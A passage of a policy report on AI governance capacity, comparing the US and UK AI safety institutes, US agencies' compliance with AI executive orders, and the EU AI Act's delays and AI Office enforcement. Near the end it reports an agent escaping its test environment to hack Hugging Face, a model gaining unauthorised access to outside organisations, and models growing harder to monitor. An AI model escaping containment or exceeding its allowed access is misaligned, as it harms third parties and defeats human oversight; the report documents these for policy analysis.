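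The institute also has the government's attention. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute, which he had asked it to publish. In the letter, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI the same day, and the institute is to publish proposals for international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need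 to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is too early to judge the implementation of these plans.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the UK institute an additional £120 million (about $161 million at the time) but did not state over how many years. If spread over four years, the increase alone would be about $40 million a year, or four times the American institute's regular budget.

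### Access without a legal right

The UK's AI Security Institute gets access to models by being useful to the companies that make them. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that its researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards and tell the developer what they find. The company gets free expert testing and some credit for cooperating with a government. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law.

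Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the institute first. Anthropic had never left the institute out before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and had reportedly given similar American organisations access. It did not publicly explain the decision at the time. The institute had recently published its unflattering results about Mythos 5, so retaliation is a natural suspicion, but there is no direct evidence of it. OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in those tests, though less often, and OpenAI still submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing before release.

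Another explanation emerged on 25 September, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The reason given was "because they're American companies". By then Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, had pointed out that Executive Order 14409 offered the US government a look at models before anyone else.

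The British institute had always needed each developer's agreement, and now it apparently needed the White House's consent too. Even if the Americans are cooperative, a 30-day first look by them leaves the British 30 fewer days before release if the release date stays the same.

On 12 October Narayan said that the institute would keep its pre-release access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). That is reassuring, but a minister's assurance in July held for less than two months.

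A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would be much less effective if a developer released a model only in the United States, or if the American government told the developer not to comply. Parliament would also have to decide whether the testing requirement covered only the model or also agents with tools, passwords and internet access, which can do far more harm than the model alone.

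### Four different shortages

The US and UK institutes show that a weak public body, often described simply as lacking capacity, can be short of one thing and well supplied with another.

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | $80–90 million a year before the increase announced in October 2026 |
| People | Highly skilled but few; no permanent director | More than three times as many staff; two directors |
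| Access | Agreements with five developers; no legal right | Models from three leading developers, with an interruption in September 2026; no legal right |
| Independence | Publication stopped in June 2026; informal reporting to the White House | Publishes findings that embarrass developers, but belongs to a government department |

The American institute was short of money and staff from the start, but it was arguably better placed than its British counterpart on access, since most of the developers are American and five of them had signed agreements with it. It lost its independence in 2026. The British institute had enough money, staff and independence, but it lacked secure access.

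Independence is the hardest of these to judge. The British institute is at least as close to its country's leader as the American one, and nobody calls that a scandal, because the public can read much of what it finds. But its independence has not been severely tested. The November letter supported what Burnham wanted to say, and results that embarrass an American company do a British minister little harm. A better test would be a finding that a system the government had bought was unsafe, though a minister could probably delay such a report.

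### Would more money have saved the American institute?

With more money, the US institute could have hired more testers, examined more models and perhaps found some of the flaws that the British institute found. In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the institute's funding to $20 million, the most that a spending ceiling in the House of Representatives allows. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the British budget before its latest increase. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the institute do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

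But the events that damaged the institute most in 2026 had little to do with its budget. The White House removed its director after four days and stopped it from publishing, and could have done the same to a well-funded institute. The institute also seems to have had little influence on the decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable. It seems to have tested the model in the days before the government acted, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the decision emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. When Amazon had concerns about Anthropic's safety, it took them to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

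More money could plausibly have helped the US institute indirectly. The institute survived the firings of 2025 partly because its experts were hard to replace and the industry valued them. With eight times the budget, it might have built a record like the British institute's, and officials might have found it harder to ignore. But it already had a high reputation in Washington when the White House sidelined it. Its small budget may also have been as much a result of low political support as a cause of weakness.

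A statute would protect the US institute better than a larger grant. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute's role into law, so that a president could not easily abolish it, and would order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of NIST's parent department, Commerce, because that department's main purpose is economic growth. Neither legal status nor a move would by itself make officials listen to the institute or allow it to publish, so a law would also need to require publication, with an exception for real secrets.

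The US government kept its promise to create an AI safety institute but later weakened it, mostly because it reversed its policy rather than because it lacked capacity. The administration could undo part of this without asking Congress for more money, by appointing a permanent director and letting the institute publish its finished reports.

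## Executive orders that gave US agencies AI duties

An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without Congress, and the next president can revoke it without Congress too, whereas a statute takes a vote of Congress to pass or repeal. Since 2019 the United States has used both executive orders and statutes to give agencies duties concerning AI, including rules for their own use of it.

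In February 2019, President Trump issued an executive order on American leadership in AI that required agencies to support research, share data and plan how they would regulate AI. His second order, in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish an inventory of their uses. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed the same month, required guidance for agencies and better planning for AI staff.

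### Forty-five duties

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether the government had carried out the two orders and the Act. They read the texts line by line, listed 45 things that somebody in government "shall" do, and searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been done. They counted a duty as implemented if the agency had produced what the text required, even if it was late. They usually counted a duty as not implemented if its deadline had passed and they found no evidence of the work. If nobody had to report publicly on a duty, or it was too open-ended to check, they generally coded it as unknown.

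| Kind of duty | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a deadline (26) | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| A specific product, no deadline (4) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ongoing, no deadline (15) | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| All 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The study's headline figure for the share of duties that could be verified is "fewer than 40%", but the share in its detailed tables, the source of the numbers above, is 27%. Several of the 12 successes were late. A report on cloud computing for AI research appeared about 16 months after its deadline, and guidance on regulating AI was more than a year late.

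All seven failures involved duties with deadlines, but this mostly reflects the coding, since a duty without a deadline can hardly be overdue. Within the two orders, agencies did slightly better on duties with deadlines (7 of 22) than on those without (4 of 17). They did worst on the statute, meeting none of its four deadlines. The researchers could verify only one of its six duties, the creation of an AI centre in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing.

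### What "unknown" means

The true rate would be 27% if agencies had met none of the 26 requirements whose status is unknown, and 84% if they had met all of them without announcing it. As with the AI companies' security scores, silence is weak evidence of failure, but it left the public and Congress unable to tell easily whether agencies had obeyed the law.

Duties to publish something are easier to check. Of the 220 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues thought might have to publish an inventory of AI uses, 168 had no uses listed anywhere. Many of these may not have used AI, so the researchers looked at 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found were using or considering it. Of those, 23 (47%) had published no inventory.

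The inventories that did exist had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had a public website about that system.

The requirement that agencies with regulatory powers publish plans for regulating AI produced even less. The White House never published a list of the agencies this covered, so the researchers identified 41 likely ones and found plans from five. That count gives equal weight to the Department of Energy's plan, which had "None" in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services' plan, which listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

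### Leadership, staff and money

Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of leadership, expertise and resources, made worse by vague instructions. They note that in 2020 about 60% of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry and less than 2% into government. They also suggest that agencies may have seen the duties as unfunded mandates and treated them as boxes to tick.

These explanations are plausible, but a search of public documents is better evidence that work is missing than of why it is missing. The researchers did not measure agencies' budgets or staffing, and they acknowledge other possible causes. AI may have seemed remote from an agency's main job. Officials may also have doubted that the December 2020 order would last, since Trump had just lost the election.

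Eight agencies published an inventory, or a statement that they had nothing to list, after a first version of the study came out in December 2022. If they could do this within about six months, a severe lack of capacity probably had not stopped them before. The study may have embarrassed them into acting, but Congress also wrote the inventory duty into a statute that December, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

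### One duty, from the statute to the personnel office

The federal government sorts its jobs into categories called occupational series. The AI in Government Act told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to create a series for AI work or update an existing one. OPM also had to estimate how many AI employees each agency had and forecast how many it would have in two and five years. Without these steps, it is difficult to know how many AI specialists the government has or needs.

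The Act required a plan by May 2021 and the series and estimates by July 2022. In November 2022 the Stanford researchers found neither. A year later Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the series still did not exist. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), OPM only partly agreed with a recommendation to complete the required work.

In April 2024, OPM told agencies' personnel chiefs in a memorandum, *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024), that it was working on these requirements. By May it had produced the estimate and the forecast, but not the series. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts only four of its 2023 recommendations as carried out by July 2025. The recommendation on the series was not among them, and the series was by then three years overdue.

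Congress gave the task directly to OPM, the agency responsible for federal job categories, so the need for many clearances is an unlikely explanation. A lack of staff or money is more plausible, but OPM was doing other AI work quickly at the same time.

### Executive Order 14110

That other work came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave agencies more than 100 tasks, many with deadlines of a few months and a named office responsible for each. It also created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work.

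GAO checked 13 of the tasks, all due by the end of March 2024, and found that agencies had fully carried out every one by June. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is not directly comparable with the Stanford study, because GAO could ask agencies for internal evidence and deliberately chose tasks with clear products. Its findings are also weak evidence about the 90 or so tasks it left out, particularly those with later deadlines. But completing all 13 is still a striking change for a government that had recently missed all four deadlines in a statute.

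OPM is the best comparison because the agency and the subject were the same in both cases. It completed all four of its tasks in GAO's sample while the job series from 2020 remained unfinished. Government Executive (2024) had reported in January on the new work and the criticism of the old. In comments quoted by Stanford Law School, Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, praised OPM's response to the order but called its delays under the Act "puzzling". He warned that without the series and the forecast, the White House's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip".

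This is partly because the new tasks were easier. OPM had to review hiring rules, coordinate hiring across agencies, issue guidance on pay and consider a type of appointment, which can take very little time. But the White House was also watching the order closely, whereas nobody with comparable power seems to have pressed OPM about the Act.

Most of the 13 tasks produced a committee, a plan or a document. Some of these were useful, but they could not by themselves make an AI system safer. The one with the greatest potential to change daily practice was M-24-10, a guidance memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, issued in March 2024. It required agencies to assess and test AI systems before using them in ways that could affect people's rights or safety.

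The guidance also fulfilled most of an older duty. The AI in Government Act had required OMB to publish such a memorandum by October 2021, but OMB did so nearly two and a half years late, and only after Biden's order made it urgent. By May 2024, GAO found only one required piece missing, a template for agencies' plans.

### What outlived the order

Revoking an executive order can undo a task that an agency had already completed. President Trump's 2020 order required OMB to publish a roadmap of its planned AI guidance. OMB argued that a separate roadmap was unnecessary because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already listed tasks and deadlines, and in July 2024 GAO accepted Biden's order as fulfilling the requirement. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

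Biden's order had also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That requirement lost its basis when the order was revoked.

The rules for agencies' own AI fared better. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept much of the old structure. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memoranda.

| Protection | March 2024 memorandum | April 2025 memorandum |
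|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Focused on risks and data quality | Also covers expected benefits and costs, and somebody must sign to accept the risk |
| Independent review | By the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Periodic, with the frequency left to the agency |
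| Notice to the public | Required in plain language | No specific requirement |
| Opting out | Required for some systems that affect rights | No general requirement |
| Appeals | Required, along with human review | Required |

The inventories have survived every change of policy since 2020. Trump ordered them, Congress made them a statutory duty, Biden expanded the instructions, and Trump's second administration kept them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* observes that the government still keeps a record of its AI systems but no longer has a duty to tell people about them. Biden's memorandum had introduced the notice and opt-out provisions, which ended with it.

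A duty is harder to drop when a statute requires it, and this probably helped keep some duties in place. In the new memorandum, OMB connects one group of duties, including inventories and compliance plans, to two statutes and two of Trump's own orders. The AI in Government Act also still required some guidance, which gave OMB a reason to replace the old memorandum instead of withdrawing it.

Agreement between the parties may matter as much as the law. Both administrations wanted agencies to use more AI, and both accepted that this required testing, human oversight and a senior official in charge. They disagreed more about discrimination. The new memorandum dropped specific duties to look for and reduce it, though agencies must still document possible effects on civil rights.

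The effect of funding is harder to judge from these cases. The US AI safety institute outlasted Biden's order on a small budget, but it also had influential supporters. A dedicated budget at least pays for staff whose job is to carry out a duty, and it lets legislators ask about that duty each year.

### Compliance since the revocation

By July 2025, GAO counted 94 AI-related requirements in force across the federal government, from five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO's auditors for this review, although the science office sent written comments.

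Agencies had made little progress on older problems. In its 2023 audit, GAO found that only ten of 23 major agencies met all the AI requirements specific to them. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information about each one, and two listed systems that were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

Nineteen months later, agencies had carried out four of the recommendations. The Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Interior had told GAO that they expected to carry out particular recommendations by the end of January 2025. By July, none of the five had completed any. The change of administration in January may explain some of the delay, since agencies had reason to wait for new instructions, but most of the expected completion dates fell before it.

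The new memorandum required agencies to publish AI strategies and compliance plans, and most did so in September and October 2025. By contrast, only five of 41 agencies had published plans for regulating AI by late 2022. In both cases, publishing a plan is weak evidence that an agency follows it.

The compliance plans omit important information. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, for instance if the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. Langevin examined four agencies and found that Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had granted any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. said they did not expect to need them. The small agency's prediction is not very informative because it was still writing its waiver procedure.

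Langevin expects the looser rules to widen the gap between agencies with AI specialists and those without. Some chief AI officers have their own technical staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated work. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials describe difficulty getting data scientists to help evaluate bids from AI suppliers. Several agencies also cite poor data and outdated computing as obstacles in their 2025 plans, according to FedScoop.

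Meanwhile, agencies have far more AI to supervise. Publicly reported uses rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 across 41 agencies (Digital Government Hub, 2026, summarising a Brookings Institution study). Better reporting probably explains part of the increase. In August 2026 OPM told agencies to include AI recruitment in their staffing plans for the following year (Bordoloi, 2026). The plans were due by 30 September, but hiring the specialists will take longer and depend on agencies' budgets.

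## The EU AI Act: delegation to standards bodies and 27 member states

Unlike an American executive order, the European Union's AI Act is a statute that no single leader can revoke. Amending it requires a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote. In 2026 they amended it to postpone the Act's longest list of duties by 16 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to apply.

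The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans a few practices, such as unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights. Chatbots must tell users that they are machines. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties. The longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. Some are standalone software for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education or policing, and others are built into products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

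### The bodies behind one hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks candidates. The Act classes the software as high-risk and the company as its provider. The provider's duties depend on work by several other bodies, and most of that work was late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) compares many of the deadlines with what happened.

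| Who | Task | Original deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament and Council | Pass the law | None | In force since August 2024, amended in July 2026 |
| European Commission | Explain which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft in May 2026, final version now due by August 2027 |
| European standards bodies | Write harmonised standards | 30 April 2025 | Still late in July 2026 |
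| National governments and legislatures | Name supervisory authorities and pay for them | 2 August 2025 | Clear in nine states by June 2026 |
| Outside assessors | No role for hiring tools | None | None |
| Provider | Control risks, check the training data, keep records, assess the tool | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Market surveillance authorities | Check tools on the market and act on violations | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

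The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not define what is sufficient. If a firm has hired few women, a hiring tool trained on data about its past recruits will have few examples of women. A harmonised standard would turn the phrase into procedures and tests that engineers can carry out, and the law presumes that a system meeting the standard complies. A provider may also comply without a standard, but it must then decide how to meet the requirement and defend that decision if an authority disagrees. The lack of standards therefore made compliance riskier and more expensive, but not impossible.

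The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. Legislators were still negotiating the Act, so the committee began work while its text was changing. Before a standard has any legal effect, experts from different countries must agree on a draft, national standards organisations must vote on it, and the Commission must accept it and publish a reference to it. In October 2025, six months after the deadline, CEN and CENELEC decided to allow publication after one successful national vote instead of two, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. This removed an approval step, but also a chance to catch mistakes.

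The Commission had little power to hurry CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations that work by consensus. Companies affected by the standards employ many of the experts who write them, and these companies can benefit from delays even if they do nothing to cause them. The Act lets the Commission write substitute rules, called common specifications, when standards fail to arrive. But the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists common specifications and alternative guidance as late too.

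Long chains of delegation cannot explain all of the delay, because the Commission was also late with its guidance on high-risk systems, which depended mainly on its own staff. Providers need this guidance to tell whether the high-risk duties apply to their products. The Act exempts tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, so software that converts applications into a standard format might escape the duties, while software that ranks the applicants would not. Many products fall between the two. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the final version was due, and took comments until 23 July. Its guidance on reporting serious incidents was due in August 2025. The Commission began consulting on a draft that September and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, still had not published a final version when the amendment passed.

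Among standalone high-risk systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an independent body to assess them before sale. For others, such as hiring tools, the provider does its own assessment and declares that the system complies. This saves time and money, but the first outsider required to examine a hiring tool may be a national authority, after employers have started using it.

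### How many states have an authority?

Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors. One market surveillance authority serves as the state's single point of contact for the Commission and the public. *Article 70* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, also requires states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, which have to come from national budgets.

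Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities under the Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that some had still not formally settled their choices a week before the deadline. Later counts of how many states have done so vary widely because they are based on different criteria.

| What was counted | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points notified to the Commission | 5 states, and 3 more awaiting a final national decision | July 2026 |
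| States that had named their supervisory authorities | 9 clearly, 12 partly, 6 unclear | June 2026 |
| States that had named bodies to protect fundamental rights | All 27 | June 2026 |
| Market surveillance authorities across the EU | About 2,000 | After August 2025 |

The data on contact points comes from the Future of Privacy Forum. Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified theirs, and Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally. The next two rows come from artificialintelligenceact.eu, run by the Future of Life Institute. The last row comes from the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which concludes that the states complied. Its count includes Germany, although the law appointing Germany's main authority was still a draft. Most of the 2,000 are presumably existing product regulators that were also made responsible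 for AI.

The second row is the best guide to whether a hiring tool would have a supervisor. By that measure, a third of the states were ready ten months after the deadline. All 27 states named their fundamental rights bodies, but this was much easier because they could list existing institutions and give them little new work.

A member state can designate its authorities and still leave unclear which one is responsible for a given case. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland, one of the states that were ready, had designated some 15 authorities. This lets people who know each industry supervise it, but someone must then decide which authority handles a hiring tool. Specialists are also scarce, so the 15 authorities will compete for them with each other and with AI companies.

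From 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act required chatbots to identify themselves and users of deepfakes to label them. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor, so Danes had rights under the new rules but no Danish body to complain to.

The European Commission can take a member state to court for missing such a deadline, and it warned in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it might open formal infringement proceedings. These usually take years, and they would have been awkward to bring while the Commission was late itself.

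A missing national authority does less damage than a missing standard. The Oakland calculation assumed that one refusal stops everything. Neither gap does quite that, but a missing standard comes closer because providers in all 27 states are waiting for the same documents. A missing authority leaves a gap in one country, and Ireland can start without Denmark. However, a provider can sell the same tool throughout the EU, so job applicants in a state with a weak authority will depend on a stronger one elsewhere to find any problems with it.

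### The Digital Omnibus

In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, still opposed a delay. She wanted the standards to be ready and the authorities in place, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Eight weeks later the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

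The Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules to standalone systems six months, and to products twelve months, after it confirmed that standards or other help for companies were available. The rules would apply by fixed final dates in any case. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Council and two parliamentary committees preferred fixed dates alone. The final law uses only fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

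| Rules | Original start | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
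| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

With fixed dates, a slow standards committee can no longer delay the rules, but the rules can't start early either. If the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them in December 2027 unless the Act is amended again. A second amendment would be easier to pass because there is now a precedent.

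The delay also has a lasting effect on tools that companies launch in the meantime. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. According to the EU's amending law, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same model without extra certification. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it could stay exempt as long as its design remains essentially the same. AI software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption, but providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

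### Repair or retreat?

The Commission and the legislators justified the delay by arguing that companies could not reasonably follow rules without standards, guidance or supervisors. The consultations before the proposal had identified those gaps. Critics saw the delay as a retreat under pressure from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

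The infrastructure was clearly missing, since the standards and most national authorities were already late before anyone proposed the Omnibus. People with no obvious stake in weaker rules also accepted the delay. According to Niestadt's briefing, Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timetable reasonable. The European Economic and Social Committee, where employers, unions and other groups advise EU lawmakers, supported tying the deadlines to the standards. The Parliament's two committees adopted their version of the Omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

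But a shortage of standards cannot explain every change in the Omnibus, because one of the duties it weakened did not depend on any standard. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed replacing this duty with a task for governments, and the final law requires companies only to "support the development" of their staff's knowledge. The Commission estimated that its proposals would save companies and public bodies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from the proposed change to this duty, while the new high-risk timetable accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

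The Omnibus also removed machinery from the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. Business groups had asked for AI in regulated products to be covered by such sectoral laws. The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment for the package because it considered the amendments technical. That reason is hard to accept, since the Commission itself valued the proposal at hundreds of millions of euros.

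The final law sets fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the same dates requested by CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Lobbying may not explain the match, because the Commission's proposal already included those dates as the latest possible ones, and the Council had its own reasons to want certainty. Industry failed to get other changes it wanted. CCIA Europe asked for companies to have a year to start marking the output of existing AI generators, the Commission had proposed six months, and the law gives them four. Telecommunications companies also failed to get the high-risk rules delayed until a year after the standards were ready.

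The legislators also tightened some rules. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also restored, in simpler form, a rule that the Commission had wanted to drop, which requires providers to register any system they judge exempt from the high-risk duties. Without this rule, the provider of a hiring tool could decide privately that its product was exempt, and no authority would know that the product existed.

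The postponement is therefore mostly a repair, though the smaller concessions around it are not. Companies had complained about the cost of the Act from the beginning, and the lack of standards gave their lobbying an argument that even supporters of the Act found hard to answer. According to a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, as did shortages of staff and money. If those fears made governments less eager to appoint authorities or press the standards bodies, some of the infrastructure was missing because of the retreat.

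In the amending law, the legislators gave the late appointment of national authorities as one reason for the delay. The governments responsible for appointing those authorities were also represented in the Council, one of the two legislators. A government that missed the August 2025 deadline could therefore vote to postpone the work that its authority would have had to do. The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication, and most states had already gone much longer than that without clearly naming their authorities.

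How the various bodies use the extra time should help show which reading is closer to the truth. In November 2026, for example, the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, such as a public employer that wants to use a hiring tool. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027, more than ten months before the duty begins. If the Commission keeps to such a schedule and the standards also arrive by early 2027, the delay will have achieved what its supporters promised.

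### General-purpose models: a shorter chain

The rules for general-purpose models involve far fewer intermediaries. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers directly, and national authorities have no power over the models. All developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models could cause large-scale harm must also assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control.

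A code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explains how to meet these duties. It partly serves the purpose that harmonised standards serve for hiring tools, but independent experts drafted it under the AI Office's direction, with comments from hundreds of organisations, and no national standards body had to vote on it. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline but before the duties began on 2 August.

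Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral and IBM had not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but the code they signed requires developers of the most powerful models to write such a framework and send it to the AI Office. A regulator can ask for these documents, although the public may never see them in full.

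Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta and other developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they meet its duties. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise anyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office describes the Office's approach during that time as very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

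Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) gives a slightly smaller figure for the unit that evaluates models.

The Omnibus has since expanded the Office's job to include supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it, but a small company that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority. The legislators wrote that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to" the EU's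 next long-term budget and its normal budget procedure, which leaves the funding to be decided later.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies around the world and mostly concerned safety and copyright. If all the companies send long replies, the safety unit will have little more than one person per company to read them.

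Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", although its duties for high-risk systems would not start for almost 15 months.

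OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office then sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, but a request for information is a preliminary step that does not commit the Commission to further action. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

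These letters are outputs that may lead the companies to test more carefully, particularly if they expect a fine, but there is no good evidence yet that they have. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In November, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the Parliament signed an open letter urging the EU to go further, through evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations, which a formal power to demand documents does not provide.

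The Act also may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers consider such testing outside the Act's scope. The AI Office has asked about it anyway, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and a court might interpret a developer's duty to reduce risks more broadly. But if the lawyers are right, more staff would not help, because only the Parliament and the Council could amend the Act to cover such testing.

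### Did the shorter chain do better?

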